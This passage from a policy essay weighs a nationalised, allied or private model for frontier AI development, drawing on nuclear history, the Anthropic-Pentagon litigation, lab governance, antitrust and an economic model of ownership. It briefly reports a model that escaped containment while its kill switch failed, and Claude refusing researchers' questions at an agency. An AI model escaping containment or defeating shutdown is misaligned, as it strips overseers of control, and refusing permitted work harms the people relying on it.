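The monopoly achieved much of what Congress wanted. The American stockpile grew from nine weapons in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953, under civilian command, and no private party ever held one. In December 1951 an experimental reactor in Idaho produced the first usable electricity from nuclear power. But the Act did not preserve the American lead. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, partly thanks to spies inside the wartime project. The Act also stopped cooperation with Britain, which had contributed scientists to that project and which tested its own bomb in 1952.

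Critics say that the monopoly held back civilian power. OODA Loop, summarising an opinion article against nationalising AI, reports the claim that electricity might have become nearly free if the Commission had not put weapons first. The criticism of the Commission's priorities is fair. Until 1954 no company could own a reactor, and engineers without a security clearance could not see the designs. The claim about nearly free electricity is hard to believe, since most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the plant, and private ownership has not brought that anywhere near zero. State ownership also does not fully explain the delay in civilian power, because Britain's state-owned Calder Hall, which also made plutonium for weapons, was feeding the grid in 1956, more than a year before the first full-scale civilian plant in the United States.

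In 1954 Congress loosened the monopoly by letting companies build and own reactors under a licence from the Commission, apply to see restricted data and patent civilian inventions. It also let the government share civilian technology with allies. The government kept ownership of the fuel, which it leased to operators, until 1964, and it kept its monopoly on weapons. The Commission owned the reactor at that first full-scale plant, in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and a local utility ran it. Few companies would invest until 1957, when Congress limited what operators would owe after an accident.

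The Commission now had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought promotion got in the way of regulation, and in 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that ran the only frontier AI project would be in a similar position, since it would be judging the safety of a system it badly wanted to finish.

When Congress passed the 1946 Act, there was no private nuclear industry to take over, because the government had paid for nearly everything. To nationalise AI today, Washington would have to pay trillions of dollars at market prices or take the companies without paying, although the US Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property. Ackerman (2026) thinks the owners deserve nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he named the Defense Production Act as the law to use, in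 a preface to the reprint of his column.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct industry for national defence. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the Act might be used without any transfer of ownership. The president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control how scarce materials and services are distributed. If a government project took up enough of the available compute, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the law still allowed private laboratories to do so. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024) reads the Act more narrowly, as a rule that companies must fill government orders before other orders, which would also leave ownership unchanged.

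### Theft of the weights

Aschenbrenner thought the danger of theft was almost enough by itself to justify a government project. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the finished product, along with any safety problems its builders have not solved. Aschenbrenner doubted that any private company could withstand a determined Chinese campaign to steal the weights. Adequate security would require staff to accept intrusive vetting, constant monitoring and work in sealed rooms, and someone would have to defend the data centres against physical attack.

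*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that a congressional commission on China has formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. It also asserts that China has almost certainly already penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this claim. Belfield offers firmer evidence, using the research institute RAND's five-level security scale. In 2024 no company met the third level, which is supposed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against a hostile state requires the fourth or fifth.

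Belfield also explains why companies will not adopt strict security on their own. It slows research and drives away staff, so the first company to adopt it would lose people to its rivals. Some measures may even be illegal for a private employer. For example, American firms generally may not turn away applicants because they are foreign, unless the government requires it.

These are good reasons for the government to impose security on laboratories and help them pay for it, but they do not show that there should be only one laboratory. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought see no reason in principle why the government could not protect several. A single project would give thieves fewer separate security systems to break and have more money to spend on each. It would also be a far more attractive target,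 and spies might start on it sooner. If it grew larger than all the laboratories it replaced, it would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that one project would probably keep the weights from weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, but might not improve the odds of keeping them from China, which would try harder.

Governments have also lost their own secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy on the wartime bomb project, was a German-born physicist with British citizenship who worked at Los Alamos. A more recent theft is closer to AI because it involved software. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. Within weeks, attackers had built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in British hospitals and in many other countries.

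### One project or several

The argument about racing is that a single national project would have more time to deal with a safety problem. Suppose that the leading American developer is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one, and that its newest system fails a safety test in a way that nobody understands. It can pause for three months before the American rival catches up. If the two American developers were one project, it could pause for eight months before the Chinese developer caught up. Aschenbrenner described such a pause as spending some of the lead. He doubted that regulation could achieve the same result, because officials would have to make hard decisions every week on ambiguous data.

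Pooling the compute of all the Western laboratories might lengthen the pause further. If it added four months, the merged project would be a year ahead of China. But Forethought expects China to respond. If China merged its own laboratories and gained five months, the lead would fall to seven months, less than before the merger. If Chinese spies stole the weights, the lead would almost disappear. A large government project might also move slowly, since it would have more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. A president who had set it up to beat China would also find it awkward to announce a pause.

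Rivalry among Western laboratories also has benefits. Competitors examine each other's models for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to build safer products when customers can tell the difference. Laws could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger. Forethought therefore thinks a single project should be compared with several well-regulated ones, which makes the benefit of merging look smaller. But governments may not pass those laws, and the main instrument in the United States so far is the voluntary accord of September 2026.

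Another argument for merging projects is safety, and it does not depend on China. Each separate project is another chance for somebody to build a dangerous system by mistake, and the least careful project can cause harm even if the others are careful. This argument is stronger the more projects a merger would end. An American monopoly would replace four or five laboratories and leave the Chinese ones running.

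Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably be a net loss, mainly because it would concentrate power. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose misconduct, the public would get worse access to advanced AI, and a small group that ran the project could more easily seize permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson call this conclusion very uncertain and list what would change their minds, including evidence that the government can secure one project but not several. Their view also depends on their estimate that the chance of AI escaping human control altogether is below 10 percent. Someone who put it much higher would give more weight to the ability to pause development.

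They think the design of a project matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the first and most expensive stage of training, plus the safety tests, and then share slightly weaker models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or several companies could continue, provided a central body approved any attempt to train a much more capable model. The second arrangement would bring much of the benefit claimed for a monopoly in the racing argument, without creating one. But it would need a regulator able to refuse powerful companies, and the United States lacks one.

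Some advocates say that a merger is coming anyway, partly because of rising costs, and that it is better to shape it early. Forethought replies that if a frontier model costs $100 billion to build and the market is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the sales and both make money, so cost alone will not reduce the field to one. The government will certainly want to be involved, but contracts and partnerships would allow that too. The Cairo Review describes formal takeover as an option that remains for a crisis and lists events that might lead to it: a model that crosses an accepted danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, an army that comes to depend on private models, or a Chinese breakthrough. Aschenbrenner expected a government project to be under way at some point between late 2026 and 2028, and the United States had not announced one by December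 2026.

### A project shared with allies

Belfield wants to keep the advantages of a single project while avoiding the rivalry and secrecy that a purely American one would bring. He proposes that the US government, its allies and the leading companies jointly build very large computing clusters in the United States and train frontier models there. The allies would include Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies he suggests include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Alphabet, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. He rejects the popular comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because CERN's work has little military use and rival states can share it.

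Belfield's model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads it under the US government, and allies such as Britain, Norway and the Netherlands share the cost. Each ally belongs to one of three tiers, which determines how much technology it receives, which contracts its firms can bid for and how early it gets the aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

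The project would grow in five phases. The partners would agree on a pilot, run it, gradually increase their investment according to the results, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Private laboratories could carry on until the fourth phase, when the monopoly would begin.

Participants would join to get access to the most advanced chips, nearly all of which American and allied firms supply. In the same paper, Belfield proposes a companion treaty that would bar countries without inspected AI regulation from importing these chips, so staying outside would put a country at a disadvantage.

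He compared his proposal with private development and with a purely national project on seven qualities, ranking the three options from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Quality | Private companies | One national project | US-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tested and safe before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
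| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse against citizens | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The ranks are Belfield's judgements, and he does not weigh the qualities against each other. He favours a merged project, yet he ranks a purely national one behind private companies on racing, conflict and misuse. Simply adding up the seven ranks gives the national project and the private companies the same total.

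Belfield claims several advantages for the allied version. Allies would share costs that might reach trillions of dollars, and they would contribute chip factories, engineers and cheap electricity. With most of the world's chip industry inside it, the project would have a clear lead and therefore less reason to hurry. Decisions would also be harder to hide. The Manhattan Project drew on a secret account that, according to Belfield, the cabinet and Congress did not know about. In an allied project, several parliaments would debate the spending, and companies would demand clear terms before investing. An adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would have to persuade many partners to agree to it.

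The argument about cost has held up worst. In 2024 Belfield thought a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms. The four biggest spenders now invest hundreds of billions of dollars between them every year, and evidently don't need governments to pay for their data centres.

The gains in openness and trust depend on how much say the allies would have. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, because voting would risk deadlock and Washington would not accept being outvoted. Allies could object or leave. Two precedents are discouraging. The June 2026 order against Anthropic gave allied users no warning, and in 1946 Congress shut Britain out after it had already handed over its research. Some allies today have more bargaining power than Britain had, because the Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines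 and Taiwan could withhold TSMC's chips. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence against China, so a threat to leave would be hard to believe. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a wider collaboration between governments.

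## The case for private control

A single government project, American or allied, would put one body in charge of the most capable models. Defenders of private control see that concentration as the main danger. They argue that several competing owners spread power more widely, and that customers, staff and investors can leave a company that behaves badly. They also argue that private builders innovate faster than officials, and that a company can refuse the state, so a government that wanted to misuse AI would first have to find a willing supplier.

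Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the general case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote it in June, soon after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. The press also reported that Trump administration officials were discussing shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Thierer opposed all these plans. He described markets as a process of discovery in which firms try different designs and business models because nobody knows beforehand which will work, and the failures drop out. If the government part-owned the industry, he argued, officials would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to pursue. He thought broad taxes and general regulations could deal with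 AI's problems without public ownership.

The history of American telephones partly supports the case for private control. For most of the twentieth century, federal regulators protected AT&T's monopoly, and the company forbade customers to attach other firms' equipment to its lines. It even banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear. When the cup's maker complained, regulators sided with AT&T, but an appeals court reversed their decision in 1956. Regulators did not open the network to other firms' devices until 1968, and a large market in answering machines, fax machines and modems followed. But AT&T was a private company throughout, and its customers lacked a choice of supplier, so this history counts against private monopolies as well as public ones.

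*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher on Windows on Theory, argues on political grounds that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, whether a government, a safety-minded company or a well-behaved AI. It accepts that the risks are real. But there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period and real terrorists when the National Security Agency built the surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed, and the essay argues that Americans gave up too much freedom in both cases. It also concedes a serious difficulty for its position. Models improve with more computing power, so the few parties that can pay for it may capture all the value.

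The competitors are also less independent than they look. Google builds rival models, rents computing power to Anthropic and owns part of the company. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion more of its shares (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and has offered to help finance its computing rent, bought about $1 billion. Four or five laboratories are still harder to capture than one, but a dispute between them would lose money for investors with interests on both sides.

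### A company that refused the Pentagon

American military and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what happened next in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), relying mostly on undisputed facts.

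In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The clause would have given officials residual control over how the military used Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct weapons by itself and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

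On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential to national security.

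Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally applied the label under two laws that Congress had passed to protect government systems from compromised suppliers. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

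Anthropic challenged one label before Lin in California and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). Lin suspended the measures before her in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling the company untrustworthy, and Under Secretary Emil Michael had complained about its statements to the press in the memorandum behind the label. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

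Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before it was punished, and that Hegseth had misused a law that covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging a military system. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once the military is running it, and the government had stopped arguing otherwise. Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the label under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Congress worded more broadly. That act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court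 Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported their holding that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but they found that training Claude to decline certain tasks was enough to meet the definition.

The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. The judges accepted that Hegseth could end the use of Claude entirely instead of reviewing its uses system by system. They found that he had skipped procedures the act required, but called the error harmless because a hearing would not have changed his mind.

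Their evidence that Claude might fail in a crisis was thin. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on Claude's refusals to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed a military operation. The refusals appear to be ones that Lin had examined at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found it undisputed that, before the department applied the label, Amodei had told it he had no objection to the operation.

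Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often read a general term at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Henderson therefore took "otherwise manipulate", which follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", to mean deceptive or subversive manipulation. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor that enforces lawful terms the government dislikes could become a national security threat. The National Law Review has since suggested the example of a software firm that can cut off customers who do not pay. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) suggests a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection.

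Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the measures she reviewed, while the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own contracts under the 2018 act. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

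A company can refuse the state and survive. Anthropic kept its two limits, and the appeals judges noted that its value had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the ban. But the Pentagon could still get AI from other companies. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater". A refusal keeps a capability from the state only if every other company that could supply it also refuses, which becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows. The premise that companies can refuse is therefore in tension with the premise that many owners should compete.

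A company can refuse the government only some things. Anthropic could turn down a contract term in February, but when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June, it had to comply within hours. The protection it did get came from a judge, who is part of the state.

Supporters of the Pentagon think the company should not have been able to refuse in this way. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, one of its fellows, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company becoming part of military systems and then keeping a private veto over lawful operations, because he thinks people accountable to the public should set the terms of war.

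The best evidence for this objection is Michael's declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An executive who took such a call during a battle would share in a military decision, and voters could not remove him. But Anthropic's limits covered only its own product, and the company had offered to help the department replace it. Thayer's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not for making a tank manufacturer stop buying Claude for its accounts department.

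### Boards, trusts and founders

Much of the case for private control depends on whether the companies' owners and directors restrain them, since that would reduce the need for outsiders to do so. OpenAI tried to build such restraint into its structure. It began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to humanity, not to the investors.

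On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to move to Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The OpenAI employees' threat to leave is the clearest evidence that staff can punish a company by quitting or threatening to. But many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a great deal. The threat served people with a stake in OpenAI's growth, while the public, whose interests the board was supposed to protect, had no similar threat to make.

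OpenAI finished reorganising in October 2025. Its for-profit subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and the cap on investors' returns was removed. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 percent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can dismiss them, but the two boards initially had almost the same members. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise nonprofits and companies in those states, had to approve the plan. They obtained one of the firmer limits on OpenAI's owners, a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, and not profit, in decisions about safety.

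Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. However, the seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

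The founders' control can end. If the group that holds the special share has fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share becomes void, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust would then be much stronger, but for now the people it is supposed to check can override it with their employees' help.

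Investors accepted these terms when they bought Anthropic's shares, which it sold at $83 each in November 2026. The company expected to raise about $117 billion, after expenses, from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Investors who dislike the founders' decisions can sell their shares, but the ordinary shareholders cannot outvote the founders even if they all vote together. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough holding may sue directors of a public benefit corporation who ignore its public purpose. People the company harms may not sue on that ground unless they own enough shares.

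### Speed and who pays for it

Private builders probably do move faster than the state in raising money, at least in the United States. A single Anthropic share sale raised more than five times what the federal government awarded in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Investors can also tolerate losses that a legislature would find hard to defend every year. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burned billions of dollars.

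Speed is an advantage only if the builders bear the losses from their mistakes, and the evidence suggests they might not. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large to insure, International Business Times reported. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so other people would bear the rest. The company also told investors that its plan depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails, according to thezvi. Each laboratory has a strong reason to hurry even if its managers would prefer that everyone slowed down.

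Thezvi also concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Ten days after the share sale closed, Amodei announced a partial slowdown anyway in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

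No official ordered this delay, and no law required it. A government would have needed new powers, or a doubtful use of existing ones, to impose the same delay. The founders' voting majority may have helped, because ordinary shareholders could not vote to stop them. But the delay is small. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and its competitors have not promised to wait. The founders could also cancel the delay at any time, and nobody outside the company has a right to object.

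The White House accord of September 2026, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, covers more companies. It followed a series of incidents with AI agents. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that in one of them, a model escaped containment, its kill switch failed, and OpenAI paused training. Under the accord, outside auditors should check that models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". TechSpot noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

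Under the accord, the companies have undertaken to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported on 4 December. They also want an independent board, which will judge whether they have kept their promises, to meet by 31 January 2027. A critical report could embarrass a company, which matters if it sells to cautious customers. The effect would be stronger if the board published its reports and someone other than the companies chose its members. But the companies undertook to assemble the board themselves, and when Trump announced it in September he did not say who would sit on it.

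### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Internal teams can restrain a company only if their members can report what they find. On 9 October, less than two weeks after the accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

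The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had told him that the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

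Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. Laboratories have secrets that their staff should not pass on, and stolen details of a frontier model could do real damage. But OpenAI investigated the complaint, judged it and imposed the penalty itself. The three researchers can move to another laboratory, a freedom that defenders of private control point to, but their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to write to outside evaluators.

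### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

Each company fears losing ground if it slows down alone. Slowing down together would address that fear, but American antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide for itself to produce less, as Anthropic did in November, but if competitors agree to produce less, courts generally treat the agreement as illegal without considering its benefits. Companies that break the law can face criminal fines, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

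Suppose three laboratories, each afraid of the others, agree not to train anything larger than their present models for six months. Customers would wait longer for better products, and the laboratories might keep charging high prices for old ones, so to outsiders the agreement would look much like an ordinary cartel. The laboratories could answer that they did it for safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that a belief that competition itself is harmful does not excuse an agreement to limit it.

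Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements in favour of the same policy are weak evidence of an agreement, but defending against even a weak claim is expensive, so lawyers will advise executives to say less to one another.

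Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both may be right, since they could have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Courts are more lenient towards competitors who share research on testing or agree on a technical standard, because this can improve products without limiting sales. A joint cap on training would be much harder to defend. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about a formal exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators.

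Existing law offers two ways round the obstacle, both through the government. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors, who then have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Companies may also lobby together for a law, even one that limits competition, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint appeals to government. The laboratories could lawfully ask Congress to impose the same six-month limit on all of them.

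## An economic test of public against private ownership

A developer racing its rivals can save months by testing a model less, and its customers may not notice until something goes wrong. Governments have long faced a similar problem with prisons and hospitals, where a private operator can save money in ways its contract does not forbid. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when a government should run such a service itself and when it should hire a company.

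They treated ownership and competition as separate matters, because a private company can have a monopoly and several state-owned firms can compete. Ownership determines who has residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. They also pointed out that regulation works much like a contract with gaps, so their reasoning extends to regulated private companies.

### The model

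One manager runs a facility, such as a prison, and a government pays for the service. The contract fixes a price and a basic standard, but the manager can still change the service in two ways. She can put effort e into cutting costs, for example by hiring fewer guards, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). She can also put effort i into raising quality, for example by finding a better way to prevent escapes, which is worth β(i) after its own costs. The values c(e), b(e) and β(i) are sums of money, and each unit of effort costs her one unit of money. She and the government can both see what she has done, but neither could prove it in court, so no contract can specify it.

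The total net gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. It is largest when a little more effort of either kind would bring in exactly what it costs. If c′ is the extra saving from one more small unit of effort, and b′ and β′ have the corresponding meanings, the best outcome requires:

c′ − b′ = 1 and β′ = 1

Suppose the manager owns the prison. She can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps the whole saving, while the government bears the loss of quality. An improvement in quality earns her nothing unless the government agrees to pay extra for it. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gains evenly when they bargain, so she gets half. She therefore chooses her effort so that:

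c′ = 1 and β′/2 = 1

She cuts costs too much, because b′ has dropped out of her calculation, and she does too little to improve quality.

Now suppose the government owns the prison and employs her. She needs permission for any change, so the two sides bargain over the saving after subtracting the harm to quality. Her position is weaker, because the government could dismiss her and have a successor carry out some of her ideas. The share of the gains that depends on keeping her is λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1. The two sides bargain only over that share, and she gets half of it:

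(λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 and (λ/2)β′ = 1

She takes the harm to quality into account, but she has little reason to make either kind of effort.

### A worked example

Let c = 4√e, b = k√e, β = 4√i and λ = 0.5, where k measures how much cost-cutting harms quality. Cutting costs by 4 units lowers quality by 1 unit when k is 1 and by 3.5 units when k is 3.5.

The private owner sets c′, which is 2/√e, equal to 1, so she chooses e = 4 and saves 8, whatever the value of k. She also sets half of β′, which is 1/√i, equal to 1, so she chooses i = 1 and adds quality worth 4. The same steps give the other rows.

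| Harm from cost-cutting | Who runs it | Cost saved | Quality lost | Quality added | Effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Private owner | 8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.0 |
| k = 1 | Public manager | 1.5 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.39 | 2.73 |
| k = 1 | Best possible | 6 | 1.5 | 8 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| k = 3.5 | Private owner | 8 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| k = 3.5 | Public manager | 0.25 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.78 |
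| k = 3.5 | Best possible | 1 | 0.88 | 8 | 4.06 | 4.06 |

The ranking reverses because the private owner cuts costs just as hard when the cuts are harmful as when they are nearly harmless. At k = 1, her effort is worth more than the public manager's caution, and she also delivers better quality overall. At k = 3.5, her cuts destroy almost as much value as they save, so her effort on them is wasted. The public manager loses little because she hardly cuts at all. The two arrangements are equally good at a k of about 2.5.

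Hart and colleagues assume that each further cut harms quality at least as much as the one before, but in this example, where b = k√e, each further cut does less harm than the last. The conditions still identify the right choices as long as k is below 4, because each further unit of effort then still adds less to the saving net of harm.

Their general results match the example. Private operation is always cheaper, but quality may be better or worse. Private ownership is clearly better when cost-cutting does little harm. Public ownership is better when the harm nearly cancels the saving and either quality has little room to improve or public managers have nearly as much reason as private ones to improve it.

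### Prisons, ambulances and hospitals

Hart and colleagues thought prisons should probably be publicly run. Private prisons in the United States were perhaps 10 percent cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid their guards less. Contracts with private prisons could be very detailed, but they included little about the quality of guards or when guards were allowed to use force. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons, although the prisons may have counted injuries differently.

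Later evidence is better, because researchers found settings where people got the private service largely by chance. Mukherjee (2021), in *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism*, studied Mississippi, which paid private prisons for each occupied bed per day and filled their beds first. Whether a man went to a private prison therefore depended heavily on whether one had just opened or expanded. Those in private prisons served about 90 more days, which offset half of the state's savings. Private prisons cited inmates more often for breaking rules, which probably delayed their release. Mukherjee found no clear effect on reoffending, but her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest increase or decrease.

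The closest test of the theory comes from Stockholm, where dispatchers choose between public and private ambulances without regard to ownership. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, compared patients who called from the same residential block. Private crews reached patients 7 percent faster, but their patients were 1.4 percent more likely to die within three years, which amounts to about 420 extra deaths for each year of service. The contracts measured speed but not deaths. Private crews also left about a third more patients at home, although the companies received a fixed annual fee and so had no financial reason to do this. Knutsson and Tyrefors blame staffing, because the private companies relied more on overtime and temporary workers and gave less training. They conservatively estimate that the lost years of healthy life were worth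 a quarter of the service's total cost, far more than the county saved.

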